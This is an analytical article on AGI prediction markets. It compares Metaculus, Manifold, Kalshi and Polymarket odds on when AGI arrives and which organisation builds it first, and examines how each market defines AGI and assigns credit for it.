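Outsiders need time to catch up, so forecasters who expect AGI sooner should give them lower odds and today's leaders higher odds. FutureSearch reports that the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland brought their AGI dates forward in early 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. If Metaculus users reacted the same way, that progress could explain both Anthropic's gain and the outsiders' loss.

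The Metaculus forecasts for the first general AI system allow a rough test:

| Date | Median | One-in-four chance of arriving after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| Early 2026 | 2031 | — |
| 7 June 2026 | December 2032 | — |
| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 | June 2041 |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

The first row comes from the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), and the early 2026 figure comes from JLW Newsletter's *AGI Timelines*. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median moved by a few months. The late end of the forecast, which matters most to outsiders, moved more. The chance of AGI arriving after June 2041 was probably no more than a third in October and was a quarter in June.

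Suppose outsiders have a 10% chance of winning if AGI arrives before mid-2041 and a 60% chance if it arrives later. With the October dates, these invented numbers give outsiders an overall chance of 26.7%, close to the actual 26.1%. With the June dates, they give 22.5%, compared with the actual 18.9%. On these assumptions, the change in dates would explain at most a little over half of the outsiders' loss.

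The order of events counts against even that limited claim. Nearly all of the fall in the outsiders' share came after 31 March, and over the spring the median date for AGI moved later, from 2031 to late 2032. JLW Newsletter attributes the median's earlier move to 2031 to a burst of model releases in February, but those releases had little visible effect on the outsiders' share by the end of March. The people forecasting who builds AGI first may also have different views about timing from the far larger group forecasting the date.

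The timing in the real-money announcement markets fits Anthropic's rise more closely. According to PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2026), Kalshi traders gave a 57% chance on 28 March 2026 that some company would announce AGI before 2030. In June the chance was 71%. The chance for OpenAI alone had risen only from 40% in about January to 44% in April. Anthropic might have made traders more confident, but the contract covers every company, and the OpenAI figures stop before June.

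The next Metaculus percentages should be a better test, because the median AGI date moved earlier by more than two years between June and October 2026, far more than in the previous eight months. If timing matters as much as it does in the invented numbers, the outsiders' share in those percentages should be well below 18.9%.

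## What would count as building AGI?

Metaculus' median dates for the "first general AI system" depend on a four-part test. Metaculus may use the same test to decide who builds AGI first, since it has listed the date question as "Date of Artificial General Intelligence", but the shared term doesn't confirm this. The choice of test matters because the four-part test includes a job for a robot, while Manifold's first-builder market leaves out physical work.

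### The Metaculus test, part by part

The date question's criteria also apply to a copy on another site, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The criteria require a single system to do four things.

The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which human judges hold conversations and try to tell the machine from the people. Participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The test is "adversarial", meaning that the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions meant to expose the machine. One pass is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed. Most commercial chatbots would probably fail regardless of their intelligence, because their makers train them to disclose that they are AIs and to refuse some requests. A laboratory would have to build a version meant to be mistaken for a person,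 and one capable of doing so might see no reason to.

The second part is a robotics task. Given suitable hardware and instructions written for people, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, without human help. Again, one demonstration is enough.

The other two parts are scores on written benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, the system needs an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject. On APPS, a collection of programming problems, it must solve 90% of those at job-interview difficulty. Only its first attempt at each problem counts, so it can't generate many programs and submit the best.

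The system must also be "unified" enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while assembling the car. This means a company can't qualify by putting four separate programs in one package.

The "weakly general" question has the same structure but easier parts. Metaculus' *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) gives its original text.

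| | Weakly general | General |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize, a chatbot award | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to; a 75th-percentile score on SAT mathematics, read from images of the pages | 90% average on MMLU and at least 75% in each subject |
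| Programming | — | 90% on interview-level APPS problems at the first attempt |
| Learning or physical skill | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Assemble the model car |

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports the researcher Ethan Mollick's view that AI had met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the conversation, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game. But those are three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all four criteria. The system's training data must also contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which outsiders can seldom check because laboratories rarely publish what they train on.

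Under either test, the official date is the day the winning system and its abilities first became public, even if the judges decide much later that it qualifies. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put about a quarter of their probability for the weakly general system on dates before 23 September 2026. Some of those forecasts were probably out of date, but the rule makes it reasonable to forecast a past date, because the first weakly general system may already exist without anybody having shown that it qualifies.

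### Tests without a robot

On Manifold, *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* requires the AI to match human professionals in at least 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024. The comparison is with workers paid up to the median salary for each job, so the AI doesn't have to match the best people in a field.

The market's creator describes three jobs in detail. A software developer must ask clarifying questions, work within large existing codebases and estimate how long a task will take. A computational biologist must form hypotheses, test them in simulations and write papers fit for peer review. A maker of educational material must improve it in response to learners' comments. An AI fails if it consistently makes critical errors that a competent professional would avoid, even if it is otherwise brilliant. It also fails if people must phrase their instructions in an unusual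 format.

A widespread consensus among AI researchers that somebody has achieved AGI overrides all of this. An AI that could do only 80% of remote jobs could still count as AGI if researchers agreed to call it that.

This test and the general Metaculus one are each harder in some ways. The conversation in the Metaculus test lasts two hours and its benchmark questions are short, so an AI could pass those parts and still be unable to carry a project through several months of work. Another AI could do every remote job in the economy but be unable to assemble the model Ferrari that the Metaculus test requires.

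Manifold's market on companies that sell access to a model uses a third test, defining AGI as a single model capable of "any Human-complete task". One trader searched for the term and found a passing mention in an online post and a blog post from 2016, neither of which gave a usable definition. The trader also asked whether the market's definition excluded Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The term seems to imitate "NP-complete" in computer science. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a large class called NP and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. By analogy, a Human-complete task might be one that an AI can do only if it can do everything people can do, but nobody has shown which tasks those are.

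*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a more measurable alternative. It adapts the test batteries that psychologists use to measure separate mental abilities in people, and combines the results into an AGI score from 0% to 100%. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. The test is purely cognitive, so it doesn't require a robot.

In Manifold's *By which years will AGI be released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?*, a system counts as AGI if it scores above 95% on the Hendrycks definition. The score is the average of ten equally weighted categories, so even a system with full marks in nine would need more than half marks in the tenth to pass. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 58%. The market's 11 traders gave a 44% chance that a released system would pass before 2030, but the date of that estimate is unknown.

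| Test | Physical work | Compared with | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI system (Metaculus) | Assembling a model car | What at least some people can do | All four parts |
| Weakly general system (Metaculus) | None | A typical college-educated person | All four parts |
| Human-level AGI (Manifold) | None | The median professional | 95% of remote jobs, or expert consensus |
| "Human-complete" AGI (Manifold) | Unclear | Unclear | Any "Human-complete" task |
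| AGI score (Manifold) | None | A well-educated adult | Above 95% |

### How the test can change the winner

A different test can change who wins as well as when, because laboratories have different strengths. Take two invented laboratories, one that specialises in software agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer) and one that specialises in robots. Suppose that they reach each ability in the following years, with these invented probabilities, and that all the dates are independent:

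| | Able to do remote jobs | Able to assemble the model car |
|---|---|---|
| Software laboratory | 2028 (60%) or 2030 (40%) | 2032 (50%) or 2034 (50%) |
| Robotics laboratory | 2029 (50%) or 2031 (50%) | 2030 (70%) or 2033 (30%) |

Under a remote-work test, the software laboratory wins if it succeeds in 2028, which has a 60% chance. It also wins if it succeeds in 2030 and its rival takes until 2031, which adds 20% (0.4 × 0.5), for a total of 80%.

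Now suppose the test requires both abilities, so each laboratory finishes on the later of its two dates. The software laboratory can't finish before 2032. The robotics laboratory has a 70% chance of finishing by 2031, and if it takes until 2033 it still wins half the time, which adds 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. The robotics laboratory now has an 85% chance of finishing first, and the software laboratory's chance has dropped from 80% to 15% although its abilities and pace haven't changed.

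Among the serious contenders, Google DeepMind has a long-standing robotics programme, and Elon Musk's Tesla builds humanoid robots. Anthropic is known mainly for software. If the Metaculus first-builder question requires robotics, that could help explain why Alphabet had 35.2% there in November 2025 and 24% on Manifold. But a robotics requirement should have lowered Anthropic's probability on Metaculus, and it was higher there (17.7%) than on Manifold (12%).

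The two Metaculus date questions give some idea of how much time could separate a winner under an easy test from a winner under a hard one. In October 2026, their medians were September 2027 and November 2030, about 38 months apart. A year earlier, the medians on the page for Anthony's question were October 2027 and June 2033, 68 months apart. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the median for the harder test moved earlier, while the median for the easier one moved by only six weeks.

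If the leader had a 20% chance of losing its lead in any given year, it would have about a 49% chance of keeping it for 38 months (0.8 to the power of 38/12) and a 28% chance of keeping it for 68 months. The 20% is invented, but opinion has shifted about that fast. Metaculus forecasters had Google's parent company well ahead only two years after one Manifold trader described Google as scrambling to catch up.

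Another Metaculus forecast seems to imply that superintelligence will arrive before any system passes the harder test. In October 2026, 357 forecasters gave a median of 28.1 months between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in about January 2030, ten months before the median date for the "general" system. Different people answered the two questions, and medians can't strictly be added. Still, many forecasters may expect the robot requirement, or the staging of the Turing test, to delay the general question long after AI has surpassed its other requirements. In that case, the organisation that wins under the general test may be the first to prioritise the model car task.

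### Are the questions too vague to mean anything?

People who follow AI closely disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that by some older definitions it came several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential abilities. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If they were right, AGI had already been built before either first-builder question opened.

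Joscha Bach, another researcher Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less material than today's models do. That definition could favour a small laboratory with a new method over the companies with the most computing power.

People can disagree about whether a system is AGI even when the definition sounds precise. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The commentator Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met that definition. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who writes a newsletter about the future of AI, replied that the model was not AGI and called for clearer milestones.

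Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a "clairvoyance test", which they attribute to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Somebody who could see the future should be able to answer a good question definitively. The guidelines give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that does poorly on this test. A clairvoyant would also have trouble with Manifold's remote-work test, because there is no agreed list of the remote jobs that existed in 2024 and nobody is likely to test an AI in all of them.

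The general Metaculus test does much better in this respect, but it measures something that many people wouldn't call AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves YES if its creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI. In April 2026 it stood at 76%, though with only seven traders. The creator's rough standard is whether the system has any fundamental limitation that would stop it from running a company, developing new medicines or fighting a war.

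Supporters of loosely worded questions have a reasonable reply, which is that a forecaster can average over the possible definitions:

chance that a laboratory wins = sum over the tests of (chance that the judge applies the test × chance that the laboratory wins under it)

In the invented example, a forecaster who thinks the judge is equally likely to use either test would give the software laboratory 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 15% = 47.5%. This forecast is coherent, but it doesn't show how much the laboratory's chances differ between the two tests. The software laboratory is the favourite only if the forecaster gives the remote-work test more than about a 54% chance of being used, so the ranking depends on a guess about which test the judge will use.

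Averaging works far better when the same laboratory leads under every test. If the software laboratory had an 80% chance under one test and 60% under the other, any average would fall between 60% and 80%, so that laboratory would be the favourite.

The real odds fall somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (or its parent company) are the top three named contenders on Metaculus, in Manifold's main market and in Manifold's market on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test. They lead both Manifold markets even though the two use very different tests. Their order is different in each of the three sets of odds, but the definitions may not be the reason, because the dates and traders also differ. This is decent evidence that a vague question can identify the leading group, but poor evidence that it can rank the companies within it.

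Vague questions also have a practical defence. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* agrees that the average Manifold market is far too ambiguous, but argues that if sites insisted on Metaculus' standard of precision, many people wouldn't bother to ask their questions. The commenter gives the example of a market on how long it would take someone to press a button that took down the front page of the website LessWrong. Adding "for the rest of the day" would have made the question reasonably clear, but the commenter suspects that people would have bet almost the same way.

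If that is typical, small flaws in a question's wording do little harm to the odds, but traders also tend to bet on the general idea of the question and ignore its exact rules. This is a bigger problem for AGI than for a website button, because people have such different ideas of what AGI is.

### Who decides, and what happens if they are unsure?

On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. According to Metaculus, they resolve it as "Ambiguous" if the facts are too unclear, and they "annul" it if the facts are clear but contradict one of the question's assumptions. Either way, nobody receives a score.

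The AGI date questions complicate this by involving a committee of three, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author chooses. On the weakly general question, the committee votes only if people dispute whether a system qualifies. On the general question, a committee vote, a direct demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can each settle the matter. Metaculus now tells question writers not to give themselves this kind of authority. The weakly general question is also due to stay open until 2200, long after its author could serve on the committee. The questions' rules don't fit well with Metaculus's general rules, though the administrators would presumably have the last word.

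On Manifold, the person who creates a market normally decides its outcome. Creators can also bet in their own markets, and James Grugett, a co-founder of the site, recalls that nearly everyone thought this was crazy when the site started. He says it is a large part of the site's success, because users can ask whatever they want without waiting for approval.

Even with a numerical test, a market's creator has to decide what counts. In April 2026 the creator of the ARC-AGI-3 market on Manifold was inclined to exclude models running inside other companies' "scaffolds" (software that helps a model plan or use tools), but had not made a final decision. If one laboratory's model needed such a scaffold to reach the required 50% and another's got there later without one, the winner would depend on that decision.

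Manifold's moderators can correct a creator's ruling if everyone agrees that it is wrong under the criteria. If the ruling is defensible, "even if poorly", they can only comment. If the criteria are unclear and the creator can't be reached, three moderators can settle the market, but only if they all agree. If they disagree, the market resolves "N/A", which cancels it and returns the traders' tokens.

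A creator can also resolve a market to a probability such as 75%, so that YES shares pay three-quarters of their full value. Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* says this is often a better way to resolve an ambiguous outcome. The creator of the market on whether the Metaculus test is too weak may do this if unsure, probably by averaging the opinions of a few AI safety researchers.

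If nobody has built AGI by 2030, Manifold's main first-builder market goes to whoever has made the most progress, so it is unlikely to end in "N/A" for that reason alone. Traders betting on the AGI score gave a 56% chance that no released system would pass that test before 2030, so the market could easily be decided this way. The market's creator would then have to compare several unfinished systems, which is more subjective than recognising a finished one.

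Metaculus doesn't score cancelled questions, so forecasters have no reason to account for cases in which the administrators can't name a winner. The published odds are therefore best read as the odds given that there is a clear winner. Suppose outsiders have a 25% chance of building AGI first, but half of their wins would be too hard to verify, compared with a tenth of the leading laboratories' wins. Outsiders would then have a 12.5% chance of a clear win and the leaders 67.5%, so an accurate forecast would give outsiders only 15.6% (12.5 out of 80). The odds would be especially likely to understate the chances of a secretive government project.

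## Which kinds of organisation could win, and who would get the credit?

Metaculus and Manifold users both give companies about a 90% chance of building AGI first, and governments about 10%. These figures depend partly on how each platform sorts the contenders, because some laboratories fit more than one category. Manifold's rules for assigning credit also favour companies over governments.

In July 2025, Metaculus showed six forecasts for the type of group that would build the first transformative AI and three yes-or-no forecasts for the first AGI. The table's last column gives Manifold's odds from November 2025, with its six company options added together.

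| | Transformative AI, Metaculus | Rescaled to 100 | AGI, Metaculus | AGI, Manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-profit company | 76% | 71.7% | 90% | 91% |
| Government | 15% | 14.2% | 11% | 9% |
| Non-profit | 5% | 4.7% | 8% | 0.7%, with universities and independent researchers |
| Open-source community | 5% | 4.7% | — | — |
| University | 4% | 3.8% | — | (in the 0.7%) |
| Other | 1% | 0.9% | — | — |
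| Total | 106% | 100% | 109% | 100.7% |

### Why the totals exceed 100%

The Metaculus answers in the table are separate yes-or-no forecasts, so they need not add up to 100%, and each median can come from a different group of people. The answers for transformative AI total 6 points more than 100%. Rounding adds at most half a point per answer, which explains no more than 3 of those points.

A total above 100% can also be consistent, because one winner can fit two categories. If the group that builds AGI belongs to both a for-profit and a non-profit corporation, both questions resolve YES. Forecasts of 90%, 11% and 8% are consistent if, for example, the winner has a 91% chance of fitting exactly one category and a 9% chance of fitting exactly two.

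OpenAI is the obvious candidate, since a non-profit foundation oversees its for-profit company. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, traders on Manifold's *OpenAI to become a for-profit by EOY?* disagreed about whether it now met the market's criteria. One thought it clearly didn't, and another expected the market to resolve YES. They were unsure whether a non-profit board still "controlled" a company in which the non-profit held 26%. That month, Metaculus forecasters gave OpenAI a 23.2% chance of building AGI first. If they thought an OpenAI win had a two-in-five chance of counting in both categories, that alone would produce the nine extra points.

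Some forecasters seem to have counted OpenAI as a non-profit. In December 2024, MaxR's question about non-profits had a median of 10% but a mean of 18%, from 71 forecasters. If all forecasts were weighted equally, the upper half must have averaged at least 26%, which is hard to explain unless some forecasters included OpenAI. On Manifold, which lists OpenAI separately, traders gave all other non-profits, universities and independent researchers a combined chance of less than 1%.

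The transformative AI categories also overlap in other ways. A company can publish a model that open-source developers then improve, a public university is arguably part of the state, and a private contractor can work on a government project.

Rescaling the six answers to 100% assumes that each is too high by the same proportion. Without that assumption, the correct for-profit figure could be anywhere from 70% (if it contains the whole surplus) to 76% (if it contains none), and the correct government figure could be anywhere from 9% to 15%.

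### How likely is a government to win?

The Metaculus forecast for a government project on MaxR's question has hardly moved from 10%. The displayed range was 6% to 15% when 90 people had forecast. Only three more people forecast in the year to October 2026, so the figure may not reflect much recent thinking.

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a much higher figure from a workshop run by the think tank IAPS. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy gave an average 34% chance that a project led by the US government would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that somebody in the US builds one by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and acquired the finished model.

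The participants split the 34% into five scenarios. For seven of the 11 participants, the scenario forecasts added up exactly to their overall forecast. Three were off by one percentage point and one by eight, so the workshop largely avoided the problem with Metaculus' separate questions. The last column below applies the rules of Manifold's first-builder market, which credit whoever leads the research and exclude "government-funded work primarily carried out by a private company".

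| Scenario | Workshop forecast | Winner on Manifold |
|---|---|---|
| Government coordinates several laboratories | 14% | Government or a company, depending on who leads the research |
| One private contractor | 9% | The company |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Government |
| Government nationalises a company midway | 4% | Open to dispute |
| Government legally compels a company | 3% | Probably the company |

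On these forecasts, Manifold's government option would clearly win in only 4% of cases, or at most 22% if every doubtful case counted as a government win. Manifold's 9% falls inside that range, so its traders could have much the same expectations as the workshop. The comparison is rough, because the US was the only government the workshop considered, and the workshop looked six years further ahead.

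The groups behind the 34% and Metaculus' 11% seem to disagree about how governments will behave. Definitions don't explain the gap, because a contractor's research group could well count as "part of a government project" on Metaculus, which should, if anything, make its figure higher.

The workshop's organisers showed participants data on 35 past US innovations in five overlapping groups. Government-led projects produced 78% of the megaprojects, 63% of the ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of the technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of the general-purpose technologies and 23% of the AI developments. Eight of the 11 participants raised their forecasts because of this data, most of them only slightly. *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a similar method and put the chance at 30–31%. In its data, the US government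 controlled 35% of innovations made during war or the Cold War and 19% of those made in peacetime. One commenter called the data "sketchy" and objected to how the post applied the idea of government control.

The 23% for past AI developments seems the most relevant of these rates, and even that may be too high for AGI. Four workshop participants pointed out that government laboratories are far behind companies, especially in talent. Four also thought that the AI in question might arrive before a slow-moving government could organise a project. This argument about timing has become stronger, because in the year to October 2026 the median Metaculus date for general AI moved more than two years earlier. Three participants, however, thought that a serious challenge from China could push the US government into acting. The average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%, so the workshop's estimates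 don't rule out the Metaculus figure.

Metaculus forecasters expect a large government effort. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for the launch of a "Manhattan/Apollo project" toward AGI was February 2028, nearly three years before the median date for general AI. That forecast is compatible with an 11% chance of a government building AGI first if the project starts too late to win, or if it mostly pays companies that then get the credit.

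### Could a nationalised company win?

Metaculus has a separate question on whether the group that builds AGI will be part of a "nationalized organization". The forecast was 12% from 69 forecasters, according to MaxR's question page, compared with 10% for a government project. If a nationalised laboratory is one kind of government project, its chance can't be higher than the chance for all government projects. Forecasters may have been thinking of a state-owned company that runs its own research, or may never have compared the two questions.

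Traders on Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* gave far higher odds in September 2025, but there were only nine of them. They put the chance of "hard nationalization" of at least one leading AI company by 2030 at 47%. Hard nationalization means that the US government either takes majority ownership and voting rights or exercises comprehensive control, for instance by making all staff federal employees and classifying all their research.

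The chances of a government takeover were 30% for xAI, 25% for Anthropic, 21% for OpenAI, 19% for Google DeepMind and 39% for any other leading firm. If these were independent, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 80%. Traders put it at only 47%, which suggests they expect the government to take over several companies or none.

The same traders gave a 78% chance of "soft nationalization", which has much milder conditions. A company would qualify if, for example, the government placed permanent liaisons with broad oversight inside it and required a federal licence for large training runs. Many people would call that regulation. The company would still be private and would presumably keep the credit for any AGI it built.

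In April 2026, the 23 traders on Manifold's market *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* put the chance of a takeover before 2030 at 23%. Seizing or copying Anthropic's models or shutting the company down would count, but an ordinary government contract would not. The market's creator also leaned towards counting a national project that Anthropic was forced to join. The market could therefore resolve YES whether the government took over Anthropic's work or stopped the company from building AGI.

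Nationalisation wouldn't necessarily put a government in first place. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes it for companies that investors have turned away from. The government would then own a laboratory that was short of money and whose better-funded rivals might already be ahead.

The timing of a government takeover would also determine who got the credit. In the workshop's scheme, a company nationalised before the decisive project begins counts as a government laboratory, and one taken over midway counts as a case of nationalisation. If the government steps in only after training ends, the AI is credited to a private project. Two participants thought the last case was the most likely, because officials might not recognise the importance of a training run until they saw the results.

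If a government nationalised OpenAI partway through developing AGI, Manifold's rules could support crediting either one, and the market's creator would have to choose. OpenAI could become a "government-led" laboratory, which counts as a government. But an acquired laboratory also gets the credit if its own people lead the research, which would favour OpenAI.

### Credit for joint projects

Under the rules of *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the partner that clearly leads the core research wins, regardless of who pays. If Meta bought Anthropic and supplied the money and computers, Anthropic would still win if its researchers led the work. If Google funded an AGI built by Stanford University, the university option would win.

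If no partner clearly leads, the credit goes to whichever comes first in the market's list of answers. OpenAI and Microsoft are at the top, followed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, other companies, governments, and universities and non-profits. OpenAI would therefore get the credit for any joint project it joined that had no clear leader, and a government could never get the credit for such a project if it included a company. If the US government brought several laboratories together, including OpenAI, people who bet on OpenAI could win even if it had contributed no more than the others.

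OpenAI's charter could lead to a joint project, because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI and to help that rival instead. A Metaculus question by jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) on which laboratories would have a "merge and assist" clause like this at the start of 2025 resolved YES for OpenAI and NO for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If OpenAI joined Anthropic when Anthropic was almost finished, Anthropic would win if it clearly led the joint team. If the two teams merged so fully that neither led, OpenAI would win because of its place in the list.

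Another Manifold market, *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?*, used the opposite rule for acquisitions. Its creator confirmed to a trader that Microsoft would win if it bought OpenAI and then led the race. If two listed companies merged as partners, the market would split the payout between them according to their values at the time.

### Owners, partners and shareholders

xAI is the simplest case. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI, as Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, reported. Manifold's option covers "xAI or another Elon Musk-led AI initiative", so the change of owner makes no difference.

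SpaceX's ownership of xAI could matter on Metaculus, which lists the parent company Alphabet as an option rather than Google DeepMind. If the site treats other parent companies the same way, SpaceX would get the credit, and Metaculus would have to rule on how to treat an option labelled "xAI". The ownership also affects the Metaculus question about AGI from a publicly traded company, because SpaceX was reportedly planning to go public in June 2026, which would give xAI a listed parent. Tesla, which is already listed, had bought $2 billion of preferred stock in xAI, according to Fortune (2026), but owning some of a company's shares is a weak basis for claiming to have developed its AI.

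OpenAI and Microsoft share an option on Manifold, so traders who back OpenAI would also win if Microsoft built AGI by itself. This matters more as the two companies become less dependent on each other. In April 2026, Microsoft announced that its licence to OpenAI's technology would continue until 2032 but no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains a major shareholder. Metaculus lists OpenAI alone, so an AGI built by Microsoft would probably fall under "Other" unless Microsoft is one of the two options whose names are not displayed.

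For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft included a term that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) describes the term in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* and concludes that the April 2026 agreement removed it. Under the old term, OpenAI achieving AGI first would have made "OpenAI/Microsoft" the winner on Manifold but also weakened their partnership.

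Google owns a stake in Anthropic, but Anthropic would still win on Manifold with an AGI that its own researchers built, because the Stanford example shows that funding doesn't earn credit. The Metaculus options suggest the same result, because a minority shareholder isn't a parent company. If Alphabet bought Anthropic outright, however, the platforms could name different winners. Manifold would still credit Anthropic if it led the research, while Metaculus would have to choose between "Alphabet" and "Anthropic", its two leading options in June 2026.

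### Close finishes and secret systems

If two laboratories build AGI a few weeks apart, Manifold's market resolves to the one that reveals its system first. The list of answers provides for joint projects, but not for rivals that reveal their systems on the same day.

It isn't always clear what counts as revealing a system. Manifold's rules mention demonstrations, peer-reviewed papers and "other verifiable evidence". Metaculus' question about when general AI will arrive uses the date of the first public description, which can be a press release, according to the copy of its rules on Manifold.

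Suppose laboratory A issues a press release on 1 March, laboratory B gives a public demonstration on 20 March, and outsiders confirm in May that A's system was as good as A had claimed. B would probably win on Manifold, because it was first to provide evidence. A would win on Metaculus if the platform applied the rule from its date question.

A laboratory might also keep its AGI secret for months. Metaculus asks forecasters how long the first AGI will have existed before its public announcement, as judged by historians 50 years later. In October 2025, the median forecast from 65 people was 1,334 hours, or about eight weeks, according to the sidebar on Anthony's question page. The displayed range ran from 11 days to nearly eight months.

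An eight-week delay in announcing an AGI could change which laboratory gets the credit. Suppose every laboratory has a 50% chance of revealing its AGI within eight weeks of building it, and the chance that it does so in any given week stays the same however long it has been silent. If a rival finishes eight weeks after the true first builder, there is a 50% chance that the first builder is still silent. If so, each is equally likely to reveal its system first, so the rival has a 25% chance overall of taking the credit. With a four-week gap the chance is about 35%, and with a 16-week gap it is 12.5%. The real chance may be lower, because a laboratory that hears of a rival's success would probably hurry to announce its own.

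The word "develop" in the Metaculus title suggests that the first organisation to build AGI should win even if it stays silent for a while. But if the administrators resolved the question before learning who was first, the rival would presumably get the credit on Metaculus too.

Traders haven't taken rumours of secret AGI very seriously. In April 2025, 159 traders on Manifold's *Will it be public knowledge by EOY 2025 that a major AI* gave a 5% chance that the public would learn by the end of the year that a major laboratory had believed it had AGI before October 2023. The secret also had to come out in time, so traders may have thought the chance that it existed was higher than 5%.

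Secrecy is likely to be a bigger problem for governments. The workshop participants gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence agencies would control a successful US government project. Such a project might stay secret far longer than eight weeks, and a company could then win on Manifold with a system it built much later.

### What happens if nobody has built AGI by 2030

Because Manifold's market falls back on whoever has made the most progress by 2030, a laboratory's fair price combines two different chances:

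price = P(AGI by 2030) × P(laboratory reveals it first, if so) + P(no AGI by 2030) × P(laboratory has made the most progress, if not)

OpenAI's price in November 2025 was 28.8% after rescaling, and traders who set that price could have seen it as either a strong favourite or a fairly weak contender to build AGI by 2030, depending on how likely they thought it was to lead without AGI. The 44% that traders in a different Manifold market gave to a system passing the AGI score test before 2030 can stand in for the chance of AGI. If traders thought OpenAI had a 20% chance of leading in a 2030 without AGI, the price implies a 40% chance of it being first if AGI arrives in time (0.44 × 40 + 0.56 × 20 = 28.8). If they thought it had a 40% chance of leading without AGI, the price implies only about a 15% chance of it being first if AGI arrives in time.

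Traders may well have been thinking mostly about who is ahead. In about April 2025, the odds in Manifold's market on who would lead the AGI race at the end of that year were close to those in *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*:

| | Leading at the end of 2025 | First to reveal AGI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 38% | 31% |
| Google | 17% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 14% | 16% |
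| xAI | 10% | 12% |

The creator of the first market planned to judge the quality of the models available at the time, which need not be connected to AGI. Traders may have given similar odds because they took the 2030 rule into account, or because they expected the leader in 2025 to stay ahead until somebody built AGI.

The 2030 rule also works against late starters. If the US government launched a project in February 2028, Metaculus's median forecast, it would have less than two years to overtake companies that have worked on the problem for a decade or more. But the Metaculus first-builder question stays open until the end of 2075, so a government project that succeeded in 2035 or a laboratory founded in 2031 could still win on that question.

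## What happens when a company simply declares AGI?

An announcement contract pays out if a company says it has achieved AGI, whether or not the claim is true. In September 2026, OpenAI's president came so close to making this claim that who gets paid could depend on the exact wording of the rules.

### What each contract requires

Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI. The rules, which Struct reproduces, make official information from OpenAI the main evidence but also allow "a consensus of credible reporting". ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* labels this "multiple sources, no tie-break". If OpenAI and the press disagree about whether the company has announced AGI, the rules don't settle which to believe.

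Polymarket leaves the ruling to an outside system called UMA. An approved user proposes an outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If the dispute escalates, holders of UMA's crypto token vote on the answer.

Kalshi's contract on OpenAI has a much shorter rule. The contract pays out if OpenAI announces by the deadline that it has attained AGI, and OpenAI is the only source for verifying this.

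Kalshi's contract on any company, which Solflare also lists, has far more exact rules. The announcement must explicitly state that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. "AGI-level", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count by themselves. Any listed company qualifies, as does a private one if at least two of the named business news sources cover it. A fairly obscure start-up could therefore trigger the contract with a press release. Kalshi can verify the announcement through the company, US securities filings or any of 19 news organisations.

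Kalshi bars anyone with inside information from trading on this contract. The ban matters more here than for most contracts, because a company's executives decide whether the event happens.

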